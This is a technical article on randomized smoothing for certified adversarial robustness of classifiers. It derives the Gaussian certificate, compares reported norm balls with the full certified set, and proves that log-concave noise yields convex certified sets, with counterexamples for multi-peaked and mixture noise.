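# Convexity of certified regions in randomized smoothing, and certificates beyond norm balls

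## What does a randomized smoothing certificate guarantee, and on which inputs?

Randomized smoothing makes the predictions of an existing machine-learning classifier provably stable under small changes to the input. It runs the classifier on many randomly noised copies of an input and returns the most common class. Because the vote averages over a neighbourhood of the input, each class's share changes only gradually as the input moves. A short calculation converts the size of the majority into a distance within which the returned class cannot change. This guarantee is called a robustness certificate.

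Certificates address adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier return a different class. Researchers have proposed many training methods to resist them, but stronger attacks later broke many of those methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, distinguishes between failed attacks and certificates as evidence of robustness. When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have missed a better perturbation. A certificate proves that no perturbation in a specified set changes the prediction.

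Papers usually report the certified set as a ball containing every perturbation up to a certain size, but the set covered by the mathematical guarantee can be larger and can have a different shape. Knowing when that set is convex is useful because a convex set that contains a few well-chosen points also contains everything between them.

### Measuring a perturbation

Write an input as a list of d numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and each number is a brightness between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, and the perturbed input is x + δ. Four measures of its size are in common use:

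- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries;
- ℓ2, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance;
- ℓ∞, the largest absolute value among the entries;
- ℓ0, the number of entries that are not zero. (Strictly this is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count as it was.)

A perturbation that changes 100 brightness values by 0.05 each therefore has ℓ1 size 5, ℓ2 size 0.5, ℓ∞ size 0.05 and ℓ0 size 100. For each of these four measures, the ball of radius r is the set of perturbations of size at most r. Zhao describes the norm ball as a threat model, an explicit statement of what the attacker may do, and warns against reading it as a complete account of which images look alike to people.

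In two dimensions (d = 2), each ball is centred on the unperturbed input. The ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is an upright square, and the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner. The ℓ0 ball of radius 1 is an unbounded cross made up of the two axes, because changing one number by any amount counts as one change.

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The disc and both squares are convex. The cross is not, because the midpoint between a point on its horizontal arm and a point on its vertical arm can lie in the empty quarter between the arms. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. The hull of the cross is the whole sheet. An extreme point of a convex set is one that does not lie strictly between two other points of the set. The extreme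 points of a square are its four corners, and those of a disc are all the points on its rim.

### The smoothed classifier and its Gaussian certificate

Let f be the original classifier, called the base classifier. At an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often on x + ε, where ε is random noise. In the standard version, the noise is Gaussian, with each of its d entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let A be the leading class at x, which is g(x), and let the top-class probability p be the probability that f returns A on x + ε.

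Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certificate on which most later work builds. Lecuyer and colleagues, and after them Li and colleagues, had already derived certificates for Gaussian noise, but with smaller radii. The 2019 result gives the largest radius that p alone can support. For two classes, or for class A against all the others together, it reads: if p is greater than ½, then g returns A at x + δ for every δ whose ℓ2 size is below

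R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(½) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The proof makes no assumption about f, which may be a neural network of any size. For a given perturbation δ, the worst case is the base classifier that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ, among all those that return A with probability p on noisy copies of x. If even this classifier returns A more than half the time on noisy copies of x + δ, so does f.

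Let X be a noisy copy of x and Y a noisy copy of x + δ. The two have Gaussian densities of the same width around different centres, and at any point z the density of Y divided by the density of X equals

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of δ. The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), that is, on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points on the far side, towards x + δ, are relatively more likely under Y.

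The worst-case classifier should return A at the points with the lowest ratio of probability under Y to probability under X. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) recalls a standard way to picture this as a knapsack problem. Each point's weight is its probability under X, and the bag must hold a total weight of p with as little total probability under Y as possible. The solution is to add points in order of increasing ratio until the bag is full.

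The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 from the theory of statistical tests, makes this exact. Let S be the set of points at which the ratio is at most some threshold t, with t chosen so that X falls in S with probability exactly p. Let D be the set on which the real f returns A, so that X falls in D with probability at least p. The sets D and S share some points, and these cancel in the difference:

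P(Y in D) − P(Y in S) = P(Y in D but not S) − P(Y in S but not D).

Outside S the ratio exceeds t, so the first term on the right is at least t · P(X in D but not S). Inside S the ratio is at most t, so the second term is at most t · P(X in S but not D). Points in both D and S cancel when we subtract, so the whole difference is at least t · [P(X in D) − P(X in S)], which is not negative. So f returns A at x + δ at least as often as a classifier that returns A exactly on S.

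For Gaussian noise a bound on the ratio is a bound on δ·(z − x), so S is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For S to have probability p under X, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ. Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ brings it closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖, so

P(Y in S) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This exceeds ½ exactly when Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ is positive, or ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

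If p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.2816, or about 0.64. At a perturbation of size 0.3, the worst-case classifier returns A with probability Φ(1.28 − 0.6) ≈ 0.75, and at 0.64 this probability falls to one half. On the usual 255-step brightness scale, an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.64 can change one value by 163 steps, 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius differently. It shows that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. A keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) falls to zero, which takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p). The paper also gives a simpler bound on how fast p itself can change, but that bound certifies a smaller radius, only 0.25 when p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. Even as p approaches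 1, it never certifies more than about 0.63σ, whereas σΦ⁻¹(p) grows without limit.

### Estimating the probability by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so in practice a lower confidence bound is used in its place. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first runs f on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, to guess the leading class. It then runs f on a fresh batch of 100,000, counts how often that class appears, and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. With a failure probability of 0.001, the bound lies below the true value at least 99.9% of the time. If the bound is not above ½, the procedure abstains.

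Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 copies return A. The lower bound is then about 0.897, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.632 instead of 0.641. If 900 of 1,000 copies return A, the radius drops to about 0.55. Sampling also limits how large the certified radius can be. If all 100,000 copies return A, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or roughly 0.99993, and the certified radius is about 3.8σ. This is true even if f returns A everywhere, in which case the true radius is infinite.

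*LipNeXt* (2026), which works on certificates without randomness, raises two objections to randomized smoothing. The method needs thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image, and it can certify an input wrongly, typically at a rate below 0.1%, which the paper considers too high for security-critical uses. The number of runs is a real problem. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) considers even 2,000 runs per input often too many for deployment, and avoids most of them by replacing the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average over inputs. The error rate seems to me a smaller problem, because lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million, with the same 90,000 votes out of 100,000, reduces the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628.

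The probability p must also be a share of all the noisy copies, including any that are discarded. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten copies because f is unsure about them, and f labels 90% of the rest as A. Then p for A is 0.09, not 0.9. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which the leading class has 57.6% of the copies that are kept. Using that figure as p gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.1.

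The certificate covers the ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A user who samples a finite number may get an abstention where the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this with perturbations slightly smaller than R. The certificate also does not guarantee that A is the correct class, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the label is both correct and certified to a given radius. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, for a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of the unperturbed images.

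The guarantee covers the ball of radius R around the input given to the certification procedure. In deployment, this is the received input, which an attacker may already have altered. Distance is symmetric, so if the original lies within R of the received input, it is inside the ball and the smoothed classifier gives both the same label.

### The true region, the certified set and the reported ball

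Three different sets appear in discussions of these certificates, and much confusion comes from using one word for all of them.

The true region is the set of inputs at which the actual smoothed classifier gives A a probability above ½. (With three or more classes, A can win with less than half the vote, but certificates that compare A with all the rest ignore such wins.) The region depends on every detail of f and on σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can differ a good deal from the region where f itself returns A. If f returns A on a ball of radius 1 and another class elsewhere, the true region disappears once σ reaches 0.651 in 3 dimensions, or 0.141 in 50 dimensions. The paper also reports a related effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.

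The certified set consists of the perturbations under which every smoothed classifier consistent with the measurements at x keeps A above ½. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, define it as the intersection of the sets of perturbations that are safe for each of these classifiers. With Gaussian noise and p as the only measurement, the worst-case base classifier for each direction is a half-space. The perturbations that are safe for its smoothed version also form a half-space, with its boundary at distance R from x. Intersecting these safe half-spaces over all directions leaves the ℓ2 ball of radius R. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other classifier consistent with p shrinks the ball further. Cohen and colleagues state the same fact as a theorem, which says that for any perturbation larger than R, some base classifier consistent with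 p gives a smoothed classifier that no longer predicts A.

The reported ball is the largest ball, in the paper's chosen norm, that is known to lie in the certified set. With Gaussian noise, the certified set is itself an ℓ2 ball, so a ball in another norm covers only part of it. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R has radius R/√d, because a corner of the cube is √d times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. For the photograph with 150,528 numbers and R = 0.64, that radius is 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step. No ℓ0 ball of radius 1 fits, because switching a single value from 0 to 1 is a change of ℓ2 size 1, which is larger than R. Non-Gaussian noise, and certificates that also use the gradient of p, produce certified sets of other shapes, so the reported ball can omit much of what the proof covers.

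The reported ball, centered at x, lies inside the certified set, which lies inside the true region. Each can be much smaller than the set that contains it. If f is linear, with two classes separated by a flat boundary, the ball touches the boundary of the true region, so no larger ball centered at x would be correct. But the true region is an entire half-space, and the certificate covers only a ball within it.

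Proposition 6 of Cohen and colleagues goes further, using an example on the real line with σ = 1. The base classifier returns A everywhere except on an interval from −t to t. At x = 0, the noisy input falls outside the interval with probability 2Φ(−t). This is the lowest probability of A at any point, because an interval of given width contains the most Gaussian noise when the noise is centred on it. With t = 0.613, the probability of A is 0.54 at 0 and at least 0.54 everywhere else, so g returns A on the whole line and the true radius is infinite. The certified radius at 0 is only Φ⁻¹(0.54), about 0.1. As t increases towards 0.674, where A's probability at 0 falls to one half, the certified radius shrinks towards zero while the true radius remains infinite.

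The proposition is consistent with the claim that R is the best possible radius. A half-space classifier could have produced the same 0.54 at 0, and under that classifier the label does change at distance 0.1. Measuring p at one point does not distinguish the two cases.

### A true region that is not convex

Widening the interval a little more changes the shape of the true region. Let f return A outside (−1, 1) and another class, B, inside, again with σ = 1. The probability of A at a point x is then

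Φ(x − 1) + Φ(−x − 1),

where the first term is the chance that the noisy copy lands to the right of 1 and the second the chance that it lands to the left of −1. At x = 0 both terms equal 0.159, and A has probability 0.32. At x = 2 they are 0.841 and 0.001, so A has probability 0.84, and by symmetry the same holds at −2. The smoothed classifier returns A at 2 and at −2, and B at their midpoint. Its true region is a pair of rays, the points beyond about 0.93 on either side, with a hole between them.

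The example extends to any number of dimensions. If f returns B on a flat slab of thickness 2 and A on both sides of it, the probabilities along the direction perpendicular to the slab are the same as on the line. This arrangement is plausible because it only requires a class that occupies two clusters with another class between them. Mohapatra and colleagues use synthetic data with one class on both sides of the other in their 2021 paper.

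So certificates at 2 and −2 would both be correct, even though not all the points between them are safe. In general, we can't assume that the true region is convex.

At 2, p = 0.843 and R is about 1.006, so the certificate from that point alone covers the interval from 0.994 to 3.006. This interval is convex, even though the certificate has to allow for the two-ray classifier, whose true region is not convex. The certified region is the intersection of the true regions of all classifiers that fit the measurement. Most of those regions may have any shape, but for Gaussian noise and a single probability their intersection is a ball. What can be proved convex when the noise has another distribution, or when the measurements include more than p?

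## For which noise is the certified set convex?

Randomized smoothing works with any noise that has a probability density, and the shape of the certified set depends on that density. A zeroth-order certificate, which uses only the top-class probability p at a single input, has a convex certified set whenever the noise density is log-concave. Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and uniform noise on a cube all have log-concave densities. With other noise, the set can have dents or consist of separate pieces.

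Write q for the density of the noise, so that a noisy copy of x has density q(z − x) at the point z. The density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function. For the densities in this section, that is the same as requiring the value at the midpoint of any two points u and v to be at least the geometric mean of the values at u and v:

q((u + v)/2) ≥ √( q(u) q(v) ).

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a concave quadratic. Laplace noise of scale b has independent entries with density proportional to exp(−|z|/b), whose logarithm is piecewise linear and concave. For uniform noise on a convex set, the logarithm is constant inside the set and minus infinity outside, which also counts as concave. A density with two separate peaks is not log-concave. The Cauchy density, proportional to 1/(1 + z²), has a single peak but is not log-concave either, because the tails of a log-concave density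 must fall at least exponentially.

### Prékopa's theorem

The main tool is a theorem that the Hungarian mathematician András Prékopa published in the early 1970s. Let h(y, w) be log-concave in y and w jointly, where each may stand for many variables. Then the function of w that remains after integrating over y,

H(w) = ∫ h(y, w) dy,

is log-concave as well. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), a review, credits this form to a paper of 1973 and adds that several mathematicians proved it independently at about the same time. Prékopa worked on optimization under random constraints, where one wants to know whether the decisions that meet a constraint with some minimum probability form a convex set. Certification asks much the same about perturbations. The theorem has travelled widely since, and *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) relates it to conditions that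 economists use in mechanism design and contract theory.

We can integrate over one variable at a time and check the result along one line at a time, so we can treat y and w as single numbers. Fix two values of w and their midpoint. Let a(y) and b(y) be the function h at the two ends, and c(y) the function at the midpoint. Joint log-concavity gives c((u + v)/2) ≥ √(a(u) b(v)) for all u and v. Rescale a and b so that each has maximum 1, and rescale c to match. For any level t below 1, the points where a exceeds t form an interval, as do the points where b exceeds t. c exceeds t halfway between any point of the first interval and any point of the second, so the interval where c exceeds t is at least as long as the average of the other two. Adding up these lengths over all levels gives the areas under the curves, so the area under c is at least the average of the areas under a and b, and hence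 at least their geometric mean, which proves that H is log-concave.

Suppose the noise density q is log-concave and the region D where the base classifier returns A is convex. The probability of A at an input w is the integral over z of 1_D(z) q(z − w), where 1_D is 1 on D and 0 elsewhere. Both factors are log-concave in z and w jointly, so their product is too. By Prékopa's theorem, the probability of A is then a log-concave function of w, so the true region, where this probability exceeds ½, is convex. Mohapatra and colleagues use this argument for Gaussian noise in a proof about certificates with gradient information.

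The slab example in the previous section fits this. B's region was convex and A's was not, and only A's true region had a hole. But we cannot assume convex decision regions if a certificate must hold for every base classifier.

### Why log-concave noise gives a convex certified set

The easy result applies to the worst-case classifier under Gaussian noise, because that classifier returns A on a half-space, which is convex. It does not apply for log-concave noise in general. Under Laplace noise in two dimensions, for example, the worst-case classifier for a diagonal perturbation returns A everywhere except in a convex region in one corner of the plane, so the region for A is not convex. The following derivation does not depend on the shape of the worst-case classifier's region for A.

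We place the input x at the origin. Let h(y) be the probability that f returns A at y; if f is deterministic, h(y) is 0 or 1. From the measurement, we know that ∫ h(y) q(y) dy ≥ p. Let L(δ) be the lowest value of ∫ h(y) q(y − δ) dy, the probability of A at the perturbed input, over all h that satisfy this bound.

For any number k ≥ 0,

∫ h(y) q(y − δ) dy ≥ kp + ∫ h(y) [ q(y − δ) − k q(y) ] dy,

because the right side equals the left side minus k times the amount by which ∫ h q exceeds p. The last integral is smallest when h is 1 wherever the bracket is negative and 0 wherever it is positive. So the right side is at least

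kp + ∫ min( 0, q(y − δ) − k q(y) ) dy = ∫ min( k q(y), q(y − δ) ) dy − k(1 − p).

The equality holds because min(0, u − v) = min(u, v) − v, and the density q integrates to 1. Write F(k, δ) for the integral ∫ min(k q(y), q(y − δ)) dy, which measures how much the noise around x, scaled by k, overlaps with the noise around x + δ. Every k gives a valid lower bound on the probability of A. The worst-case classifier of the Neyman–Pearson lemma turns both inequalities into equalities when k is its threshold on the density ratio, so the best of these bounds is exact:

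L(δ) = max over k ≥ 0 of [ F(k, δ) − k(1 − p) ].

A perturbation δ therefore belongs to the certified set exactly when some k satisfies

F(k, δ) > ½ + k(1 − p).

Now let q be log-concave. For a fixed k, the set of δ satisfying this condition is convex by Prékopa's theorem. But the certified set is the union of these sets over all k, and a union of convex sets need not be convex. Letting k vary along with δ avoids this problem.

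Put k = eˢ. The logarithm of the integrand in F is then the smaller of s + log q(y) and log q(y − δ). Each of these is concave in (y, s, δ) jointly, and the minimum of two concave functions is concave. Integrating out y leaves a function of (s, δ) that is log-concave. Since averaging two values of s means taking the geometric mean of the two values of k, this gives

F( √(k₀k₁), (δ₀ + δ₁)/2 ) ≥ √( F(k₀, δ₀) F(k₁, δ₁) ).

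Suppose δ₀ is in the certified set by virtue of k₀, and δ₁ by virtue of k₁. Then the right side is greater than

√( [½ + k₀(1 − p)] · [½ + k₁(1 − p)] ) ≥ ½ + √(k₀k₁) (1 − p),

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So the midpoint of δ₀ and δ₁ meets the condition with k = √(k₀k₁), and it too lies in the certified set. Unequal weights give every other point of the segment in the same way, with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. The certified set is convex.

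The last step also has a geometric interpretation. The logarithm of F(eˢ, δ) is concave in (s, δ), while log(½ + (1 − p)eˢ) is convex in s, so the pairs (s, δ) for which the first exceeds the second form a convex set. The certified set is the projection of that set onto the space of perturbations, and is therefore convex, because projection preserves convexity.

The same proof works for any positive level in place of ½, so L is quasi-concave, meaning that the perturbations that keep A's guaranteed probability above any given level form a convex set. The proof needs a fixed level, so it does not cover certificates that compare a lower bound for A with a separate upper bound for the runner-up class. That comparison involves a sum of two functions like L, and a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. The gap matters little in practice, because implementations usually take the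 runner-up's probability to be 1 − p (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*), which brings back the level ½.

The quantity 1 − F(k, δ) is called a hockey-stick divergence in information theory. It is central to differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics about people without revealing whether any one person's record was included. There too, one adds noise and asks how well an observer could tell the noise from a shifted copy. For symmetric log-concave noise in one dimension, *Differential privacy for symmetric log-concave mechanisms* (2022) reduces this comparison to two tail probabilities. The derivation above is similar but works in many dimensions, where the direction of the shift matters as well as its size.

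### Uniform noise on a cube

Let each entry of the noise be uniform between −λ and λ, independently of the others. Noisy copies of x fill a cube of side 2λ, and noisy copies of x + δ fill the same cube moved by δ. As long as no entry of δ exceeds 2λ in size, the two cubes share a fraction

O(δ) = (1 − |δ₁|/2λ) × (1 − |δ₂|/2λ) × … × (1 − |δ_d|/2λ)

of their volume. The worst-case classifier returns another class everywhere outside the original cube. This costs it nothing, since no noisy copy of x ever lands there. It also returns another class on a part of the shared region, up to the probability 1 − p that the measurement leaves open. At x + δ the probability of A is then O(δ) − (1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and the certified set consists of the perturbations with

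O(δ) > 3/2 − p.

Yang and colleagues give the corresponding formula for uniform noise on a set of any shape. When the input moves, the set moves with it, and the probability of the other classes can grow by at most the fraction of the moved set that lies outside the original set.

With p = 0.9 and λ = 1, the cubes must share at least 60% of their volume. A perturbation of a single entry can then reach 0.8. In general this limit is 2λ(p − ½), which is also the radius of the largest ℓ1 ball inside the certified set. On the diagonal in two dimensions, both entries can reach 0.451, for an ℓ1 size of 0.90, so the certified set is a diamond with sides that bow outwards. Its area is 1.50, compared with 1.28 for the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.8 inside it.

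In 100 dimensions, each entry of a diagonal perturbation can reach only 0.0102, but the perturbation's ℓ1 norm can reach 1.02. Adding dimensions raises this limit only slightly, because with these values no perturbation in the certified set has an ℓ1 norm above −2 log 0.6, or about 1.022. For uniform noise on a cube, an ℓ1 ball therefore understates the certified distance in any direction by at most about a fifth.

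### Laplace noise, and independent log-concave noise in general

When the entries of the noise are independent and δ changes only one entry of the input, comparing noisy copies of x and x + δ only involves that entry. *Optimizing Noise for f-Differential Privacy via Anti-Concentration and Stochastic Dominance* (2023) states that, in one dimension, log-concavity is equivalent to a monotone likelihood ratio. This means that if the noise is shifted to the right, the ratio of the shifted density to the original never decreases from left to right. The worst-case classifier therefore returns A everywhere to the left of a cut-off t, chosen so that noise centred at zero falls below t with probability p. If the noise is symmetric, a shift of size t reduces the probability of A to exactly one half.

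For Laplace noise of scale b the cut-off solves 1 − ½e^(−t/b) = p, which gives

t = −b log( 2(1 − p) ).

With p = 0.9 and b = 1, this distance t is 1.61. The certified set extends up to t in both directions along every axis. Since it is convex, it also contains the convex hull of these axis points, which is the ℓ1 ball of radius t. This matches the ℓ1 radius for Laplace noise that Teng and colleagues derived in 2019. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the noise entries are drawn independently from one symmetric, log-concave distribution, the largest ℓ1 radius is the value that a single entry falls below with probability p.

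Convexity gives this radius quickly, but one can also derive it by changing the entries of the input one at a time and applying the one-dimensional bound at each step. The step sizes add up to the ℓ1 size of the whole perturbation. *Log-Concave and Multivariate Canonical Noise Distributions for Differential Privacy* (2022) uses this kind of composition to show that independent log-concave noise gives the same privacy against ℓ1 shifts in many dimensions as in one. The step-by-step argument yields the ball but does not determine the rest of the set.

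For Laplace noise, the certified set extends well beyond the ℓ1 ball. In two dimensions, with p = 0.9 and b = 1, by the Neyman–Pearson calculation it reaches about 0.98 in each entry along the diagonal. The ℓ1 norm there is 1.96, compared with 1.61 on the axes. In high dimension, Yang and colleagues find that the largest ℓ∞ ball in the set has radius about bΦ⁻¹(p)/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this radius is 0.023, and the corner of the cube has an ℓ1 norm of about 71.

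The diagonal gains a lot under Laplace noise because a small shift of one entry changes the density by only a small factor everywhere, so a single noisy value is weak evidence about which centre it came from. Over d independent entries, this evidence accumulates like √d rather than d. The diagonal gains little under uniform noise on the cube because a single entry outside the original range proves that the centre has shifted, and the chance of seeing such an entry grows in proportion to the ℓ1 size of the shift.

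The ℓ1 radii depend strongly on p. The table compares the three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 per entry.

| Top-class probability p | Uniform on a cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close, but its radius cannot exceed λ, which is 1.73 here. Laplace noise has the heaviest tails of the three and gains most when the vote is nearly unanimous.

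### Noise with several peaks

If the noise is not log-concave, the certified set can be disconnected, even on the real line. One example uses p = 0.95 and noise that is uniform on the union of ten evenly spaced intervals. Each interval is a tenth of a period wide, where a period is the distance from the start of one interval to the start of the next.

A shift of exactly one period moves nine of the ten intervals onto original intervals. Only a tenth of the noise falls outside them, so A keeps a probability of at least 0.85. Shifts of two, three and four periods leave at least 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. These four shifts are in the certified set, but a shift of five periods is not, because the bound drops to 0.45.

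A shift by half a period moves every interval into a gap. A base classifier that returns A on the original intervals and B in the gaps is consistent with any p up to 1, and it labels every noisy copy of the shifted input B. The certified set therefore consists of nine separate pieces, one around each whole number of periods from −4 to 4. The central piece extends 0.045 of a period to either side, and the outermost pieces only about 0.008. Checking the shifts of four periods in both directions and filling in everything between them would certify perturbations that are certain to change the label.

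Convexity also matters for numerical methods. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) computes certificates for noise with any continuous density, without deriving a formula for each. It uses bisection to locate the edge of the certified set, which it calls the robustness boundary, along a given direction. The bisection starts with one perturbation inside the set and a longer one outside, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. A second routine searches over directions for the point where the boundary is closest to the input. For log-concave noise the bisection is sound, because a ray from the centre of a convex set leaves it only once. For the ten intervals, bisection between four and five periods would settle just above four, nearly 90 times the true radius of 0.045.

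The distributions that Hong and colleagues tested avoid this problem, although several, such as the Cauchy and Pareto, are not log-concave. Each has independent entries with a symmetric, single-peaked density. Increasing the size of any entry of δ therefore moves two centred intervals further apart in that coordinate, so the overlap F(k, δ) cannot grow for any k, and L never rises again along a ray. The search over directions is a weaker point, because missing the worst direction gives too large a radius. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their approximate optimization may not always yield a strictly valid certificate.

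Convexity also matters when a system discards some of the noisy copies. Khilji and colleagues prove that the Gaussian certificate stays valid for the vote among the remaining copies if the system keeps exactly those that land in a fixed convex set. Their proof uses the fact that a log-concave density stays log-concave when restricted to a convex set. They also show that a connected set is not always enough. With an L-shaped set and σ = 0.15, they construct a classifier whose label changes after a move of 0.01, although the usual formula gives a radius of about 0.0103.

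### Mixtures of Gaussians

Log-concave noise is sufficient for a convex certified set, but not necessary. If the noise density depends only on the ℓ2 distance from the centre and decreases with it, then L depends only on the ℓ2 norm of δ and decreases with that norm, because two balls overlap less the further apart their centres are. The certified set is then an ℓ2 ball, however heavy the tails of the noise. Mixtures of Gaussians of different widths, which people sometimes propose as smoothing noise, can give convex or non-convex certified sets.

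Rostermundt and Anderson, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Mixture-of-Gaussians Randomized Smoothing*, define their noise as the sum of K independent Gaussian vectors with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_K. In the two-class case, they prove a certified ℓ2 radius of σ_max Φ⁻¹(p), where σ_max is the largest of these standard deviations. But a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The noise is therefore log-concave, the certified set is a ball, and the standard formula gives the larger radius √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) Φ⁻¹(p). For ten standard deviations spaced evenly from 0.25 to 0.5, the square root is 1.21, so the radius they prove is less than half the standard one.

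A mixture usually means that each noise vector comes from one of the Gaussians, picked at random. Rostermundt and Anderson attribute their improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the samples that narrower Gaussians place closer to the input. That explanation fits this kind of mixture better than it fits a sum, but their radius does not hold for such a mixture. Suppose 60% of the noise vectors come from an extremely narrow Gaussian and 40% from one with σ = 0.5, and let f return A everywhere except on a small ball around x + δ. At x, nearly all noisy copies get the label A, so p is close to 1. At x + δ, the narrow noise stays inside the small ball, and A's share drops to about 40%. The certified set is still a ball, since the noise density depends only on distance, but it is far smaller than the formula for σ = 0.5 gives.

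Mixing separately in each entry can make the certified set non-convex. Suppose p = 0.9 and the noise has two independent entries, each drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.01 with probability 0.3 and from one of standard deviation 100 with probability 0.7. The perturbation (1, 0) affects only the first entry, and shifting the wide Gaussian by 1 hardly changes it, so the original and shifted noise distributions overlap by at least 0.697. Taking k = 1 in the formula for L shows that A still has probability at least 0.597. The same bound holds for (0, 1).

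Their midpoint, (½, ½), is not in the certified set. Put x at the origin, and let f return B on two strips, where the first or the second coordinate is within 0.05 of ½, and A everywhere else. Noisy copies of x land in the strips less than 0.1% of the time, so this classifier is consistent with the measurement. After the perturbation, each coordinate falls in its own strip with probability at least about 0.3, so at least one does with probability at least about 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and the smoothed classifier returns B. As with the Cauchy distribution, every ray leaves the certified set only once, but the set has a dent between the axes.

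### Which shape of noise suits which attack?

So far, we have derived the certified set from a given noise distribution. Yang and colleagues instead fix the norm that limits the attacker and look for the best noise. They start with uniform noise on a set S of volume 1. If S is convex, moving it a small distance in some direction puts part of it outside its original position. The volume of that part equals the distance times the area of the shadow S casts in that direction, and it is also the most probability the other classes can gain. The best S keeps this gain small even in the attacker's best direction.

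The answer is the Wulff crystal, a shape that the physicist George Wulff described in 1901 when he studied which form a crystal takes to minimize its surface energy. For an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacker, the construction measures the size of a vector z by the average of |z·v| over the extreme points v of the attacker's ball. The Wulff crystal is the unit ball of the dual norm, which is the set of points whose dot product with every z of size at most 1 is at most 1. It is a cube for ℓ1 perturbations and a ball for ℓ2. For ℓ∞, it is a rhombus in two dimensions, a rhombic dodecahedron in three, and a polytope too complicated to sample from easily in high dimension.

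The Wulff crystal is the region that the noise fills, not the certified set. Uniform noise on a cube produces a certified set close to an ℓ1 ball, and the match improves as p approaches one half.

Every Wulff crystal is convex, because it is the unit ball of a norm. Yang and colleagues prove that, for small perturbations, the crystal is the optimal support for uniform noise among all sets of the same volume, including non-convex ones. So the best uniform noise, in this sense, is log-concave and its certified set is convex. For general densities, they prove only that, among symmetric densities whose level sets enclose the same volumes, those with crystal-shaped level sets are best for inputs where p is barely above one half. This leaves open which density is best at p = 0.99, and convex level sets alone do not make a density log-concave.

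Their experiments suggest that using only log-concave noise sacrifices little certified accuracy. Against ℓ1 perturbations of size 1, uniform noise on a cube reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet and 59% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40% and 39% for Laplace noise. Heavy-tailed noise with cube-shaped level sets, which is not log-concave, only matched uniform noise after tuning. Against ℓ2 perturbations, heavy-tailed noise with spherical level sets only matched Gaussian noise. Much of the advantage of uniform noise came from training, not from larger radii at equal p. Networks learned to classify images with uniform noise more accurately, and this difference vanished when the researchers rotated the noise so that its cube no longer lined up with the pixel axes.

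The results of Hong and colleagues slightly favor the opposite conclusion. They trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using noise whose entries have density proportional to exp(−|z/α|^β), which is log-concave when β is at least 1. Against ℓ1 perturbations, the best β on their grid was 0.75, just outside that range. Its score, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, was 2.84, compared with 2.74 for Laplace noise (β = 1). MNIST is an easy dataset, so p is usually close to 1, where heavier tails give larger radii. Against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, the best β was 2.25, which gives log-concave noise with slightly lighter tails than the Gaussian.

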